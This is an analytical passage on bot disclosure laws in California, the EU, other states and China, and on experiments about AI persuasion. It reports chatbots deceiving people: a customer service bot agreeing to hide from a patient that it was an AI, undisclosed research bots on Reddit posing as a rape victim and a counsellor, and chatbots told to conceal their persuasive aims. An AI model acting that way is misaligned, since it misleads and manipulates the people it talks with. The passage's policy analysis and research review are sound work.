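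The legislature removed these duties. This answered the objection about wrongly flagged humans but left nobody responsible for looking for bots. That probably helps explain the lack of recorded enforcement.

In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue that the problem remains even without a reporting system. A label may identify nobody, but when the operator of an unlabelled account denies that it is a bot, the state has to find out who or what is behind it, and can unmask a person who broke no law. American courts protect anonymous speech, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Lamo and Calo also think that bot laws fit their stated purposes poorly and could help platforms or other governments censor speech. They don't conclude that every such law is invalid, but they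 urge legislators to be cautious and to remember that people also use bots to inform, entertain and criticise.

A court could demand good evidence of automation before it orders anyone to reveal a name, as courts already demand evidence of defamation when someone sues an anonymous critic. That would protect most humans, but also any bot that doesn't leave good evidence.

In 2025 the EFF argued that requiring all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, to say they are not human would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. It said that some chatbots only deliver answers people wrote in advance, so requiring a label on them compels human speech. The Assembly committee called both points debatable. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* that constitutional protection may weaken as a machine's choices become less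 traceable to a person. The committee reasoned that restricting a language model's speech may not restrict any person's speech, because nobody writes the model's sentences in advance. But it accepted that someone might tune a bot so closely to their own views that a label would burden their rights.

Barrett was writing only for herself, and the committee's other main authority is weaker than it looks. The committee quoted a federal appeals court, which said in a 2018 case about charities reporting their donors to New York that judges "routinely" uphold disclosure requirements. Three years later the Supreme Court struck down California's very similar requirement that charities report donors' names. American courts would probably still uphold a law requiring a short factual notice in commercial chats, because they give the government more room to require plain facts in commerce. It is much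 less certain that they would uphold a law requiring a notice on every political bot.

### Bots that nobody can find

Disclosure laws work best on operators willing to obey them, and the operators who do the most harm are not. *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves*, a magazine article about the California law, warned that the state government was not equipped to identify bots, either in advance or afterwards. Identifying them has become harder since. According to the Assembly committee, researchers have used models like those behind ChatGPT to set up social media accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. The committee also cites an estimate that between 25 and 68 per cent of Twitter accounts in 2022 were bots, a range wide enough to suggest that outsiders can't reliably identify them.

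Bot disclosure laws are also hard to enforce against operators abroad. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians over the covert campaign around the 2016 election, and none of them has stood trial. Paid staff using false names wrote much of that campaign's material, and a law about bots would not have applied to them even if they had been in California.

### What California added later

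The 2025 bill, AB 410, would have brought the bot law close to Russell's right to know. It dropped the intent requirement and the limit to sales and votes. Under the committee's amended text, anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have to make sure it disclosed what it was at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. The duty covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human. Public prosecutors could seek $1,000 per violation.

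To show why the duty to answer truthfully matters, the committee cited a 2024 test by WIRED of a customer service bot from the company Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot readily agreed to hide from the patient that it was an AI. The 2018 law would not apply to such a call, because its purpose is not to sell something or influence a vote.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill. One of its members had once built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever a local council in the Bay Area was due to discuss surveillance technology. It was openly a bot, but the group expected whistleblowers to use similar tools in future and wanted the law to cover only harmful deception. The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. The Senate's Appropriations Committee held it without a floor vote that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*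 (2025).

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must give clear notice that it is not. Nobody has to prove intent. A person who suffers an actual injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement no longer depends on a prosecutor. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum still expects continuing uncertainty over which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

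Two laws signed in September 2026 go further. The first provides that a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue "shall not represent that a customer service chatbot is a human" (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). This is a true ban on impersonation, because a company can't make up for the false claim with a notice elsewhere on the page. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The second law keeps the general notice requirement for companion chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027 it also requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. This addresses Russell's worry about lifelike carers more closely than any notice does, since a child can know that a companion is software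 and still believe that it loves them.

### Other states, Congress and China

The law firm ZwillGen finds similar disclosure rules in Colorado, Utah and Maine, though they differ in when disclosure is required. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose that its chatbot is an AI only when a consumer clearly asks, although members of licensed professions must volunteer this in some high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law applies in trade and commerce whenever a reasonable consumer might be misled. New York requires AI companions to give notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues.

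Congress has considered such laws since 2018, when Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed that social media companies make users disclose their bots. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would make chatbots disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

A federal law could also override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and the official summary of AB 1609 still listed the 2018 bot law as existing law in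 September 2026. The order called for legislation that would spare state laws on child safety, so California's rules for children are less likely to be overridden than its rule for customer service.

China had a labelling duty before most of these laws. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" have required conspicuous labels on simulated human conversation that might confuse or mislead the public. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI services that form emotional relationships with users. The draft would require providers to tell users prominently that they are not dealing with a person, remind them with pop-ups at first use and at each new login, and prompt them to take a break after two hours. Because the Chinese state already decides what people may read, its rules are poor evidence that a disclosure duty is compatible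 with free speech.

### The European duty

The broadest disclosure duty in a democracy is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The duty applies regardless of intent and is not limited to sales, votes or companionship.

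The EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Amendments passed earlier that year delayed a different duty, to put machine-readable marks on generated content, but only for systems already on the market. That delay ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

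The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, interpret the duty as covering bots on social networks but not recommender systems, because nobody converses with those. The duty also does not apply to a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but a company is not exempt merely because someone could have intervened. Providers outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use their system's output, and open-source systems are not exempt. Researchers may leave out the notice when they build a system solely to test whether people can tell it from a human.

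The provider need not tell people that they are dealing with a machine if this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the context. In Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, two lawyers from the firm Stibbe expect disputes over what counts as obvious. They say a provider must consider everyone likely to use the system, including children and elderly people if it is open to the public. The more human a system seems, the weaker the claim that its nature is obvious. This is sensible, but it means the exception will be easiest to use for systems that people are already unlikely to mistake for humans.

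The European Commission writes in its guidelines that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Article 50 itself includes only the first requirement. The addition is reasonable for an agent negotiating a contract. But if a regulator applied it to a dissident's political bot, the bot would have to identify the dissident, and the objection about anonymity would apply again.

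The draft that Russell called a ban on impersonation in his PoliticsHome article contained a duty to inform much like the final one, with an exception for obvious cases. In *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the law firm Paul, Weiss interprets the final article as requiring transparency rather than restricting AI. A company may give its chatbot a human name, a human voice and an invented childhood if it tells users at the outset that they are talking to an AI. Police may use an undisclosed chatbot to investigate crime where the law authorises it. The article is also less than a right, because it puts a duty on companies and lets people complain to a regulator but does not itself give a deceived user a claim for damages.

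Russell's description is accurate enough for an ordinary unlabelled bot, though, because a machine cannot pass as a person to someone who has just been told it is a machine.

### A friendly bot with opinions

Suppose an energy lobby group builds a chatbot called Maya and gives it an account on a large social network. Maya poses as a retired teacher. It befriends people in private messages, asks about their children, and argues for nuclear power over several months. Everything it says about reactors is accurate. No election is approaching, and Maya isn't selling anything.

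California's 2018 law allows this. Maya is a bot and the group intends people to think she is human, but it isn't seeking a sale or a vote. A prosecutor might argue that changing someone's politics in March is meant to influence a vote in November, since the law sets no time limit. The prosecutor would have to prove both that purpose and that the group was deceiving people about the content of her messages. Her invented teaching career might be evidence of that deception, but her claims about reactors would not be, because they are accurate.

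The companion chatbot law is harder to apply. Maya fits the definition of a companion, and a reasonable person would be misled, but the duty falls on whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available. If the group ran Maya in its own app, it would have to tell users that Maya is not human. On someone else's social network, the group only has an account, and the company that runs the network may not have known that Maya was software. A court could decide either way, and a user who sued would also have to show an injury.

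In the EU, the same conduct has been unlawful since August 2026. Maya talks directly with people, it is far from obvious that she is a bot, and the group is the provider because it built the system. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system into service "under their own name or trademark". The group might argue that it isn't a provider because it used only Maya's name, but regulators are unlikely to accept secrecy as a defence.

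The result is less clear if the group rents a chatbot that normally announces itself and finds a way to turn this off. Article 50(1) binds the provider, so the group is liable under that rule only if it has changed the system enough to become a provider itself. Article 50(4) requires professional users to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It could cover Maya's public posts, but probably not her private messages, where she does most of her persuading.

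The group could also lawfully continue in both places by hiring people to read each of Maya's drafts, think about it and press "send". Her new friends would receive the same messages from the same invented teacher, and neither California's bot law nor Article 50(1) would require anyone to tell them that a bot wrote the messages.

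## Do the rules protect people? What experiments show

A rule that made Maya announce herself would help her new friends only if they could not already tell that she was a bot, and only if knowing it changed how they responded to her. How much this matters depends on how much she can change their beliefs. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from paid volunteers in online surveys, so it is a weaker guide to how people respond in ordinary life.

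### Can people tell a machine from a person?

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test roughly as Alan Turing described it in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages for five minutes with two partners at once, one human and one machine, then decided which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

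Judges did much worse than that against GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. They picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and rarely wrote more than a few words, and in 36 per cent without this persona. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so they could recognise a weak imitation.

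The persona was a short piece of text that any customer could write. This is an argument for binding the person who uses a bot, as California's 2018 law does, because a maker can release a fairly recognisable model and a user can disguise it in minutes. (Even the version without a persona had instructions to pass as human, so neither figure describes a chatbot on its default settings.)

Most judges made small talk, and about a fifth of games included a direct question about whether the partner was human. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions. Knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots did not reliably help. A state defending a bot law could cite this last finding, since American courts ask whether public education would work as well as a restriction on speech.

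The judges knew that one partner was a machine, though, and people who aren't looking for a bot would probably be worse at spotting one. Someone who chats with Maya for months has more chances to notice something odd, but newer models may be harder to detect.

### The Zurich bots

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed bots to reply to people on r/changemyview who were not looking for bots. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Some of the bots' replies were based only on the post. Others were also based on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from past posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

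The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that these replies won deltas 17, 18 and 9 per cent of the time respectively, against 3 per cent for human comments. It also said that no user had raised concerns that the comments came from AI.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Nobody had consented to it, and it broke the forum's rules. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the bots had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and that the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the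 comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience.

The case shows that bots can argue in a busy forum for months without anyone publicly objecting, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive they are. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, after dropping those that had since been deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. The human commenters were whoever chose to reply, so they weren't a randomised comparison group. Users also award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

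Even the lack of complaints is hard to interpret, because the forum's rules discourage members from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, so some may have suspected a bot and kept quiet. None of the comments were labelled, so we can't tell whether a label would have helped. The released comments don't record which model or method produced them, so outsiders can't check whether posing as a rape victim was more persuasive than making a plain argument.

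A disclosure law might not have stopped this. California's 2018 law covers bots that seek a sale or a vote, and these bots mostly sought neither. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act was not yet in force. Even now it might not apply, because the team said a researcher reviewed every comment, and the European Commission's guidelines exempt messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

### Does telling people help?

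Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label.

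Suppose that 1,000 people read the message without a label and another 1,000 read it with the AI label. The first group would move 9,350 points in total and the second 9,440. The difference of 90 points is less than a tenth of a point per reader, which is well within the range of chance. After adjusting for the policy and for readers' initial support, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.73 points less persuasion per reader with the label to 1.96 points more. If the label reduced persuasion by the full 1.73 points, it would remove 1,730 of the 9,350 points and leave more than four-fifths of the effect. We cannot tell from these figures how many readers changed sides, because the same average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot.

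Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the messages were factual, and the researchers had corrected errors in them. The label also used the term "expert AI model", which is more flattering than "bot".

Some studies find that labels do affect how people judge content. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that AI rather than a human had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels also make content seem less accurate but have limited broader effects. These findings are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, since someone can think less of a source and still be influenced by its argument. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its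 influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which explicit warnings that a chatbot was sycophantic lowered trust in it without reducing its influence. A basic notice that the chatbot was AI did not lower trust.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports a very different result from an experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a financial company. A voice chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as proficient human staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Unlike most survey participants, these customers might otherwise have taken the caller for a human, and they could hang up. A label may help mainly by letting people leave before the persuasion starts. Most survey experiments cannot detect this effect because they pay people to stay.

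*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test so far of the European disclosure duty and acknowledges that the test has this limit. In the week before the duty took effect, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinion moved 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. But 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label added almost no information. The experiment is therefore good evidence about openly artificial chatbots but poor evidence about Maya. However, the paper cites a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which found that AI conversations were similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

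A third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points. This is the most promising result for anyone drafting a disclosure rule, but people learned both the chatbot's purpose and that it had been told to hide it, and their effects can't be separated in this experiment. People may also stop noticing such disclosures once they see them every day.

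Disclosing a commercial purpose worked less well in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. Of every 1,000 shoppers, 224 chose a sponsored book using ordinary search, and 612 did so after talking to a chatbot instructed to promote those books. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the number was 555. That drop of 57 could be due to chance. Perhaps shoppers saw little harm in taking a sponsored book that sounded good, whereas people who read that a campaign's chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim had a reason to resist.

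### How far AI moves beliefs, and how

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. On average, these conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

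Russell argued that AI propaganda, unlike older propaganda, can use knowledge of the individual and feedback. These experiments suggest that feedback matters more. Giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 points. To test feedback, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn, this model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.32 points for openly released models, but less than one point for commercial ones. It also made a small open model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a duty that binds only the large AI companies would not cover some persuasive models.

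The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, and models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims. But the instruction also reduced accuracy. With it, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because when the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a law that removed every false claim might leave most of the persuasion intact.

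The following year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. Among people who at first opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. A speed limit on chatbots would be easy to check and wouldn't require anyone to judge whether their claims are true, but it would make them less useful for everything else.

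People in these experiments mostly could not tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt the persuader had lied. The AI's effect mostly faded, though, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A single conversation therefore seems to do little lasting damage, but Maya talks to her friends every week, and none of these experiments tested that.

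### Do recommender systems change their users?

Russell claims that recommender systems make users more predictable by changing what they want. In a 2022 paper he cited to the Senate, he and his co-authors simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what they saw. A system trained to maximise engagement over many steps learned to shift those preferences. They then reduced the effect by penalising shifts that departed from a baseline they considered safe. The simulation shows that rewarding engagement can produce this behaviour, but it can't show that real people change in the same way, because the researchers chose how the simulated users' preferences would change.

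Experiments on real feeds have produced mixed results. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. They gave some a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic one. After three months, they found no significant change in polarisation. In a parallel experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable change in attitudes. But these users had already spent years with the algorithm, and Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study.

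Later experiments on X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy up or down the feeds of about 1,250 people. Within ten days, warmth towards the opposing party changed by about two points out of 100, falling for those who saw more of these posts and rising for those who saw fewer. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on moved users towards more conservative views on some issues, but turning it off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. This may partly explain why the 2020 experiments, which removed the algorithm from people used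 to it, found so little.

These experiments don't establish Russell's claim, because they measured opinions and feelings rather than predictability. A platform could test the claim by randomly giving new users either a feed that maximises long-term engagement or a chronological one. Months later, it could show both groups the same articles and compare how accurately a model predicts their clicks. The model would need equal amounts of data on each group, since more data alone can improve its predictions.

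Some scholars think the worry is exaggerated. *From Panic to Policy*, an article on foreign propaganda, cites research by Eady and colleagues that found no significant link between exposure to Russia's 2016 online campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. It also cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people mostly ignore attempts to sway them. This is a fair objection to using survey experiments to predict elections. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's bot for that long. The objection is less convincing for chatbots that people choose to talk to every day, which the research on 2016 could not have covered.

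### What a regulator could measure

Russell's definition concerns what reaches people, so the most direct measure would be the share of false claims in a random sample of what they see. Volunteers could donate their feeds and chats for fact-checkers to rate. But someone would still have to decide what is true, and a sample with few false claims could still contain a great deal of one-sided persuasion.

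Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, instead propose measuring people. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people use constructive, true information over other information to reach sound judgments and decisions. They suggest testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones, what they do as a result, and what they share. Such a test must include true claims, because otherwise someone who rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Even then, a government could raise scores through education while the information environment got worse.

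A regulator could also test products directly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a policy with one of four companies' chatbots or to a comparison group that saw nothing political. Adding groups with and without the required disclosure would show whether the disclosure reduces persuasion. Inspectors could test customer service bots by posing as customers and asking whether they are talking to a person. Feeds are harder to test because only the platform can easily randomise them. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some platform data but doesn't oblige platforms to run experiments for them.

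The choice of measure matters because an operator can meet a disclosure rule without becoming less persuasive. If the law required a statement of purpose, the energy lobby could write that Maya "shares information about energy", which is true and would probably put nobody on guard. Checking only whether users notice a label would be cheaper than any of these tests, but it could badly mislead. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8 per cent of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it, but the chatbot persuaded them as much as it persuaded people who saw no label.
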